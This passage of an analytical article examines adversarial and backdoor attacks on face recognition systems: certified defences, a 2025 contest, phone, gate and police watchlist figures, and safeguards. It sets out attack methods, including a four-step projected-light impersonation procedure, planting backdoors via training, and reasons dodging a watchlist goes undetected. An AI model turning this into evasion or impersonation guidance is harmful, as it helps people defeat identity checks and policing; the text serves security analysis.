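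Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network got 8.7% of unaltered pairs wrong, nearly five times the error of the worst undefended network, even at the threshold that best separates the pairs. At a strict false match rate, the system would probably reject many more genuine users. Training also takes much longer because every update includes a nine-step attack.

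Against attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of capping the change to each pixel, the advantage over undefended networks shrank to between two and four times. The benchmark did not include attacks that use glasses or stickers, which change a small area by far more than 8 levels.

JPEG compression appears to help against the simpler attacks in the middle columns but not against the stronger one in the last column, where 0.75 falls within the undefended range. Random resizing worked better, but an attacker can average the calculation over many random sizes, so its figures may also depend on the strength of the attack.

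### Guarantees that also cover new faces

Defences that only resist known attacks may fail against new ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the decision, whichever method the attacker uses. Khan and colleagues' theorem gives such a proof, but it is useful only if L is small, where L is the limit on how far the embedding moves for a given change to the image.

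Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, obtain a small L by blurring the network's response. They add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting embeddings:

g(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

If every embedding f(x) has length 1, they prove that

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖, with L = √(2 / (πσ²)) ≈ 0.80 / σ

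Their system assigns an image to the nearest class template. If c₁ is the nearest template and c₂ the next, the distance from g(x) to the boundary between them is

γ = (‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2 ‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The printed formula squares the length in the denominator, but it should be unsquared to give a distance. A change to the image smaller than γ / L cannot alter the answer.

The same limit works for a threshold. Let the score be s(x) = g(x) · t, where t is a template of length 1. The score can't move further than the embedding does, so the decision stays the same for every change with

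‖δ‖ < |s(x) − τ| / L

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and σ is 1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so L is 0.80. A genuine user who scores 0.70 has a margin of 0.40, so no change shorter than 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 can make the system reject them. A stranger who scores 0.10 has a margin of 0.20, so no change shorter than 0.25 can make the system accept them.

These changes are small. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, and a change of length 0.50 spread evenly over them alters each by about two thirds of one brightness level. The 8-level noise in *FACESEC* can have a length of about 6, twelve times the guarantee. A sticker that covers a fifth of the crop and alters each value there by 100 levels makes a change of length about 34.

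The example also favours the defence. Noise with σ = 1 obscures much of the picture, so a real network would have difficulty scoring 0.70. With σ = 0.25 the face is easier to recognise, but L is four times as large, so the guarantee for the same score shrinks to about a sixth of a brightness level.

The proof assumes nothing about the training data, so the limit L also holds for a stranger's photograph. But the margin may be smaller for strangers. If the network separates them less well than the people it trained on, their scores lie closer to the threshold and the guarantee covers smaller changes.

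Pautov and colleagues tested the method on classes missing from the training data, with templates built from one or five images. One test used 100 bird species for training and another 100 for testing. The method estimates the average over all possible noise by sampling, because the exact average can't be computed, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Processing 1,000 noisy copies of an image took about 0.04 seconds on a data-centre processor, and 100,000 copies took nearly 5 seconds. The method gave no answer for between 1.2% and 3.8% of images because they were too close to a boundary.

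A newer approach builds the limit into the network. The main layers of *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) multiply their input by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect it without stretching it. The whole network then has an L of at most 1 and needs no sampling. Earlier networks of this type rarely had more than a few hundred million adjustable weights, but Hu and colleagues trained one with two billion.

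They tested it on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, training a separate version for each size of change. For changes up to a length of 0.14, the network classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee the right answer for 41.2%. For changes up to a length of 1, which again comes to about two thirds of a brightness level per value in an image 224 pixels square, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. That 22.4% was 8 points higher than the best earlier result for this type of network. These are closed-set object tests, and a face system would need its guarantee to hold at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower.

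### A contest with new faces and new attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a contest at the IJCB biometrics conference. Entrants received photographs from LFW and CelebA, along with versions altered by ten attack methods. The organisers tested the entries on a private set of images resembling visa photographs, with 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. They computed the attacks without access to the entries, using a public ArcFace network as the surrogate where an attack needed one.

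The private test used four kinds of attack, three of which were new to the entrants. Two of the new attacks do not depend on a network's gradients. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other altered the most significant bit of the pixel values, which leaves visible damage. The third new attack, SI-FGSM, is a gradient attack that uses several scaled versions of the image to improve transfer. The fourth attack, PI-FGSM, also uses gradients but works in patches, and it was already among the ten training methods.

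In one track, teams built detectors to tell altered photographs from clean ones. The winning entry, from a team at two Italian universities, was a small network trained to recognise each of the ten attacks separately. It added up their scores to decide whether an image was altered. It missed only 0.19% of the altered images but flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Another team's detector flagged only 0.4% of the clean images but missed 8.7% of the altered ones.

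A detector looks for traces of tampering, which does not require identifying the face, so new people should reduce its accuracy less than new attacks do. The results fit this. The best detectors caught most of the attacks almost perfectly on unfamiliar faces, but all of them did worse on the black grid. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector with few false alarms scored 0.99 overall and 0.77 on the grid.

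The other track was for face recognition systems designed to keep working under attack. The table shows the best entry from each of the three teams. The first row gives the error rate on unaltered photographs, at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The other rows give attack success rates.

| Test | FaceNet with blurred input (%) | Image restoration, then IR-SE50 (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
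|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, equal error rate | 4 | 13 | 39 |
| Dodging, black grid | 71 | 73 | 54 |
| Dodging, most significant bit | 82 | 100 | 95 |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 41 | 28 | 41 |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14 | 21 | 41 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 20 | 14 | 47 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6 | 11 | 47 |

The winner blurred each photograph before passing it to a FaceNet network pretrained on CASIA-WebFace. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for the entry's good results against SI-FGSM. But the table doesn't include the same network without blur, and the entry was far more accurate than its rivals before any attack. The runner-up's architecture is also closer than FaceNet to the ArcFace family used to compute the attacks, which may have helped the attacks transfer to it.

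Adversarial training came last, which seems to contradict *RobFR*, but this network recognised faces badly even without an attack. It made errors on 39% of unaltered photographs (first row), where a coin toss would give 50%. Under the two gradient attacks, its equal error rate rose only to between 40% and 41%, so most of the attacks' apparent successes were mistakes it would have made anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training.

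Dodging did more damage than impersonation for the two leading teams, but less for the adversarially trained entry. This contradicts Tremoço and colleagues' statement that dodging did more damage for every team.

The organisers prepared the altered images in advance, so no attacker adapted to a defence. Someone who knew about the blur could include it when calculating the alterations, much as Parlayıcı and colleagues strengthened an attack by including the alignment step. The contest's attack success rates are therefore closer to a minimum than to what a determined attacker could achieve.

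### Backdoors have the same difficulty

Attackers may also need a result from known people to carry over to strangers. In a backdoor attack, they tamper with a network's training rather than a photograph at the gate. They might add pictures of people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses to the training data, all labelled as one target person. The network then learns to identify anyone in those sunglasses as the target, but otherwise seems to behave normally. Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, points out that companies often outsource the development of face recognition, which gives outsiders an opportunity to plant a backdoor.

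Most earlier research on backdoor attacks against face recognition used closed-set classifiers. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in classifiers trained on up to 100 people, then used the resulting embeddings to compare other faces. The backdoors worked in simple classification but performed poorly in open-set recognition.

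In one test with a hat as the trigger and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an ArcFace network with the backdoor mistook the wearer for the target 74% of the time. But it also missed 41% of genuine pairs from LFW when nobody wore the hat, so an owner would be unlikely to deploy it. On FaceNet the backdoor worked only 28% of the time, and the network missed 45% of genuine pairs. A likely reason for the missed pairs is that a classifier for 100 people needs to preserve only the features that distinguish those 100, so training it can damage the embedding for everyone else.

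Voth and colleagues solved the attacker's problem by changing the training loss. One part of the new loss keeps the network's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the other produces the false match when it is present, as Dane describes in an earlier bachelor's thesis on the method. Dane reports that the attack is highly effective on open-set systems. Dane also warns that defences built against the older, closed-set backdoors do not apply to realistic attacks, because those backdoors would not have survived in an open-set system.

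## What does this mean for phones, gates and watchlists?

Phones, passport gates and police cameras all use open-set recognition, but their attackers have different aims. A thief wants a phone to accept them as its owner, while a wanted person wants to pass a police camera without triggering an alert. Vulnerability to this second kind of attack, called dodging, therefore matters a great deal to the police but hardly at all to a phone's owner.

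| Use | Decision rule | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | Verification against the owner's template | To match the owner |
| Passport gate | Verification against the passport photograph | To match the passport's holder |
| Office door or boarding gate that asks for no document | Open-set identification among staff or passengers | To match anyone enrolled |
| Check for duplicate passports or licences | Open-set identification among existing holders | To match no one |
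| Police watchlist | Open-set identification among wanted people | To match no one |

Airports already use the third arrangement, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) on access control examined it.

In a duplicate check, the attacker has a passport and applies for another under a false name, so their new photograph must not match the old one. If the passport office accepts photographs as files, the applicant controls every pixel and can add faint digital noise. In the other four uses, a camera normally takes the picture, so the attacker has to put the pattern on their face or find a way around the camera.

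### Why a closed set seldom fits

A phone usually has one enrolled person. A closed-set classifier with one name on its list gives that name to every face, so a phone that used one would open for anyone. The manufacturer could add other people's faces to the list, but the phone would still open for any stranger who looked more like the owner than like anyone else on the list.

A passport gate would need a classifier trained on every passport holder who might arrive, and the operator would have to retrain it whenever a country issued a new passport.

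Police watchlists change often and include very few of the people who pass the cameras. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's record of live face recognition in London, lists 16,843 watchlist entries on 6 January and 17,909 three days later. On 23 April, cameras on Tottenham Court Road scanned about 56,000 faces, and the system raised 14 alerts. A closed-set classifier would have matched every one of those faces to someone on the watchlist.

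Closed-set recognition suits collections in which everyone is known, such as photographs of a film's cast. The uses in the table require a way to reject strangers, so closed-set recognition isn't a safer alternative for them. Operators can still change the threshold, the number of stored photographs and the checks around the system.

### What an advertised error rate covers

Vendors often advertise results from NIST's tests, which use ordinary photographs. The impostors in these tests, as in all the error rates defined earlier, are "zero-effort", meaning they have not tried to look like anyone else.

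These figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's summary of NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October. NIST lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers, though not every algorithm has a result in every test.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Genuine pairs missed, best algorithm (%) | Genuine pairs missed, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
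| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in a million | 0.24 | 3.85 |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28 | 4.70 |
| Border photograph and self-service kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34 | 13.17 |

Capture conditions matter more than the choice among the best algorithms. At an unattended kiosk, the best algorithm failed to match one genuine pair of photos in 30, and the median algorithm failed on about one in eight. An operator with a long queue has a reason to lower the match threshold, but doing so also makes impersonation easier.

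NIST compared only people of the same sex in these tests, which makes the false match rates more demanding than rates measured on random pairs. But even an impostor with no technical skill can have a better chance of matching than the zero-effort rate. If the false match rate is 1 in a million, someone who can choose among 1,000 stolen passports has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them matches by luck. Choosing the passport whose holder looks most like the impostor improves those odds further.

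*FACESEC* left open how much of a mask's effect comes simply from covering the face. An older NIST test on the same page helps answer this. NIST drew plain masks over the lower part of border photographs. In the March 2023 results, the lowest miss rate among Neurotechnology's competitors was 0.15% without masks and 0.72% with them, at a false match rate of 1 in a million. Covering the lower face therefore does little to defeat the best commercial algorithms, though the public networks in *FACESEC* may have been much more sensitive to it.

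Published figures for one-to-many searches can describe two different tasks. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that an algorithm from Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches among 1.6 million mugshots. This is a rank-one hit rate, which doesn't measure how well an algorithm rejects people who aren't in the database.

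For a watchlist, the relevant figure is the share of enrolled people the system misses at a given rate of false matches for strangers. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of enrolled people when one in a thousand searches for strangers returned a match. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes a looser NIST setting of three in a thousand, intended for civilian uses. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it placed first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests, including searches of 12 million mugshots. None of these results involves anyone trying to fool the system.

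### What it takes to guarantee a false match rate

An owner who sets a threshold on test photographs hopes the false match rate will stay the same for new people. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) works out when the owner can be sure of this.

If the owner has one photograph of each of 1,000 people, the photographs form 499,500 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 999 of them, so they give a less reliable estimate of a rate of 1 in 100,000 than the same number of independent pairs would. A face that resembles many others, which Khazem calls a "hub", can raise hundreds of scores. If the sample contains no hub, the owner may set the threshold too low for a population that has some.

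Khazem proves how cautious a guaranteed threshold has to be. Let m be the number of people in the sample, α the false match rate to guarantee, and ρ the share of the population against whom a hub reaches some high score. The owner computes the threshold from the sample alone, and the guarantee must hold for every population, with or without hubs. If the sample contains no hub, the probability that the threshold is at or below the hub's score is then at most

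(m + 2)α / (2ρ)

For 1,000 people, a target of 1 in 100,000 and a hub that resembles everyone (ρ = 1), this is 0.5%. The threshold must almost always be higher than the hub's score, and a threshold that high may also reject many genuine users. Khazem tested two rules of this type that come with a guarantee. With 1,000 people, neither can accept anyone at a target stricter than about 1 in 500.

Khazem's own method, COVE, also looks at the photographs in the current comparison:

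1. Add the two photographs to the sample, which gives N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs.
2. Rank the score of the current pair among all N pairs.
3. Accept if the rank is no worse than αN, rounded down.

If the two photographs show different people, drawn from the population in the same way as the sample, the current pair is equally likely to be any of the N pairs. Its chance of ranking among the top αN is therefore at most α. With 1,000 people in the sample, there are 501,501 pairs, so for α = 1 in 100,000 the current pair must rank in the top five.

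Khazem tested this on photographs of objects, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, but not on faces. The usual method, which sets the threshold from all pairs as if they were independent, produced false match rates up to 2.87 times the target. COVE's median rate was almost exactly on target.

The guarantee has conditions that many face recognition systems don't meet. All the photographs must be taken in the same way, but a passport gate compares a passport photograph with one from its own camera. The people must also come from the same population. When Khazem calibrated COVE on six categories of product and tested it on six others, the false match rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the target. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over many possible samples. The false match rate for any particular sample could be above the target, and in Khazem's tests it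 typically was almost half the time.

The proof relies on an image's score having the same chance of every rank. An attacker breaks this assumption by designing an image to score highly against the target's photograph, so the guarantee does not apply. Khazem explicitly excludes deliberate lookalikes and attacks on the camera.

Under COVE, any one probe, even a hub, can succeed at most about mα/2 of the time, or 0.5% in the example. The same limit should apply to a master face whose designer knew neither the sample nor the enrolled person. But this limit offers little protection, because 0.5% is 500 times the target.

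### A watchlist in figures

The Metropolitan Police publish the threshold, the size of the watchlist and the number of alerts for every deployment. The figures for 6 January to 7 September 2026 total about 4.1 million faces and 2,400 alerts. Police confirmed 13 of the alerts as false, about one for every 310,000 faces.

The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the 12 months to September 2025. The system led to 962 arrests in that period, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

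An overall rate can hide differences between groups. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of those ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The minimum threshold was 0.64 in every deployment in 2026. That value is on the scale of the force's NEC software, so it can't be compared with the cosine similarities in the research papers. The counts are more informative. Checking 4.1 million faces against a typical watchlist of about 17,700 people takes more than 70 billion comparisons, and there was one false alert for every five to six billion. The rate is this low partly because the cameras captured some faces too poorly to match anyone, and partly because the threshold is far stricter than the one in NIST's border tests, which allows a false match rate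 of 1 in a million.

A strict threshold protects passers-by, but it also makes dodging easier. The record can't show how often anyone dodges, because a successful dodger is counted among the faces seen but doesn't trigger an alert.

Two other deployments show the same gap in the evidence. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Perhaps no wanted people passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed them. *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (Biometric Update) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces, with one false alert, and contributed to 173 arrests. The two deployments had nearly the same false alert rate despite the large difference in arrests.

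To measure dodging, the police would have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the cameras, some with an adversarial pattern, some with a plain covering and some with neither.

### Patterns in front of a real camera

Most of the attacks in earlier sections altered image files. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, shone a pattern onto the faces of live volunteers. Their attacker works in four steps:

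1. Photograph their own face and obtain a picture of the target.
2. Match the projector to the camera, so that each part of the pattern lands in the right place and in the right colour.
3. Compute a pattern on a public network that still works when the head moves, turns or comes closer.
4. Project the pattern and face the camera for about 30 seconds.

The attacks on FaceNet and SphereFace relied on full knowledge of the networks, while those on a commercial system used patterns computed on FaceNet. The thresholds were set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

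| System | Impersonating one fixed target | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 23 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| SphereFace | 21 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Commercial system | 15 of 25 | 7 of 10 |

The results on the commercial system show that a transfer attack can work through a real camera, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals run from about 41% to 77% for impersonation and from 40% to 89% for dodging. All 25 impersonators had the same target, the actor Rowan Atkinson, so the impersonation interval doesn't account for differences between targets.

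An impersonation counted as successful if any frame in the 30 seconds passed the threshold. That is reasonable for a phone that checks repeatedly, but too generous for a gate that takes one picture. It makes sense to count dodging as successful only if it works in every frame, because a watchlist camera needs only one good frame to raise an alert. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they used this standard. They also report no trials with plain light, so some of the dodging may have come from glare.

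Some attempts failed because the light covered so much of the face that the software couldn't find it. That failure keeps an attacker locked out of a phone, but it would help someone dodge a watchlist on the street, because the software can't match a face it never finds.

The equipment limits where the attack could happen. Strong light can wash out the projected pattern, and the projector needs careful focusing. A thief alone with a stolen phone could set this up, but someone at a staffed border gate would struggle to do so unnoticed.

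*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) describes a newer attack in which a trained network takes a picture of the attacker and one of the target and produces a patch in a single pass. Earlier methods needed a new search for each target. Claudel and colleagues pasted the patches into image files and left physical tests to future work.

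Their impersonation attack succeeded about 27% of the time on FaceNet, but they don't report the number of attempts or the threshold. On average, the patch raised the similarity score against the target from 18% to 48%, while the score against the attacker's own face fell only from 75% to 69%. As with the photographs that matched two people at once, a classifier with both people on its list would usually still identify the attacker, but a passport gate compares the face only with the target's.

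The dodging results come from pictures of whole pedestrians, not faces, but they include a comparison with a random patch, which most face studies lack. On a network not used to design the patch, a score for how well a search finds a person's other pictures was 72% without a patch, 68% with a random patch and 0.4% with the adversarial one. Covering part of the picture therefore had little effect by itself. A patch designed to look natural was much less effective, lowering the score only to 43%.

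Together, the two studies make physical attacks plausible, but they don't show how often one would succeed at a working gate or in front of a police van.

### Masks, replays and deepfakes

Attackers can also fool a face recognition system without exploiting a flaw in its network. They can wear a realistic mask of the target, hold up a screen that replays a video, or feed a deepfake into the software in place of the camera's picture. In these attacks the network receives an image that looks like the target and correctly reports a match. An adversarial pattern instead causes the network to make an error, either a false match or a missed one, that a person looking at the same picture would not make.

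Standards for deliberate attacks differ by how the fake reaches the software. ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows something to the camera. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks, in which false data reach the software without coming from the camera. Adversarial glasses fit the definition of a presentation attack, but ISO/IEC 30107 leaves the choice of fakes to the tester, so a product can pass without being tested against such glasses. An injection detector could catch an altered file, whatever its pixels contain, if it detects that the file did not come from the camera.

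NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, allow a face to unlock an account only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but this rate again refers to zero-effort impostors.

The best-documented failures in policing are false matches of innocent people, with no attack involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. In London, police detained the community worker Shaun Thompson in 2024 after the live face recognition system misidentified him.

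Cases of wrongful detention are weak evidence of how common adversarial attacks are. Someone wrongly detained by police knows it and can complain or sue, but a dodger has no reason to report a success, and a gate's log records a successful impersonator as an ordinary traveller.

Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a law the British government plans, which would require police to show through independent testing that their face recognition technology isn't biased by age, gender or race. That could reduce errors like these, but testing on ordinary photographs would not measure how easily someone can dodge recognition.

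### Which safeguards stop which attacker

Most safeguards work against impersonation, where the attacker has to obtain a positive result. They do much less against somebody who wants no result.

| Safeguard | Against matching a chosen person | Against matching anyone enrolled | Against matching no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Stops many masks and replays, but perhaps not a pattern on a live face | The same | Little help |
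| Limit on attempts | Stops attackers who learn from repeated tries | Also limits how many faces they can try | No help |
| Hidden scores | Makes the attack harder to design | The same | The same |
| Second factor | Strong, unless the attacker has that too | Very strong | No help |
| Human review | Helps if someone checks acceptances | The same | Helps only if someone checks people who raised no alert |

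**Liveness checks** look for signs of a real person, such as depth, skin texture or a response to a prompt. Someone wearing printed glasses is a real person and can blink or turn on request. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that checks designed to detect masks and printed photographs would also miss projected light, but did not test this. A watchlist camera can't prompt passers-by for a response, and someone trying to avoid recognition doesn't need to pass a liveness check.

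**A limit on attempts** stops an attacker from using the target system to refine a pattern. But an attacker can instead refine it on another network, as Kaznacheev and colleagues did with their forehead patch, and then need only one attempt on the target. The limit should also count comparisons, not just button presses, because a camera that tests every frame for 30 seconds gives the attacker hundreds of chances after one press.

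**Hiding the scores** has a similar weakness. An attacker learns less from a gate that shows only "accept" or "reject" than from one that displays a similarity score. But if the same software is sold as an online service, the attacker can rent it and read the scores there, as Paik and colleagues did with Amazon's service.

**A second factor** makes the biggest difference at a door that opens for any employee. If each person also had to show a card, the door would check the face against one template instead of the whole gallery. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of Paik and colleagues' five master faces matches on ElasticFace would fall from 99% to about 0.4%. The attacker would also need a stolen card. On a phone the protection is weaker, because a thief already has the device. A PIN would help if the phone required both it and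 the face, but not if either one were enough.

**Human review** can catch an impersonator whose face plainly differs from the passport photo, if an officer looks at people the gate accepts. In London, officers review alerts and speak to the person before deciding what to do. The Metropolitan Police say that no false alert has led to an arrest, though Thompson was detained after one.

Review depends on the reviewers' training and habits. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that British inspectors found investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match from a stored image. In a survey of 779 users of the national police database, nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*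 reports that, for live recognition, the data regulator found that the Metropolitan Police do not refresh officers' training or officially record who has completed it.

No amount of checking alerts will find a dodger, because officers never see the people who raise none. Different measures are needed:

- A passport office can take photographs itself instead of accepting files, which removes the chance to add digital noise.
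- A border gate can ask travellers to take off glasses, hats and masks, and refer anyone whose face it can't read to an officer.
- A watchlist camera can compare many frames from several angles, so that a pattern has to work in all of them.
- Police can store several good photographs of each wanted person, though the extra comparisons also bring more false alerts.

The police could also lower the threshold and accept more false alerts. With the ArcFace thresholds in the earlier worked example, allowing ten times as many false matches would force a dodger to turn the embedding only about 4° further. If NEC's software behaved the same way, the 13 false alerts in London between January and early September would have become about 130, and each could lead officers to stop an innocent person. The extra 4° might not stop an attacker with a strong pattern.
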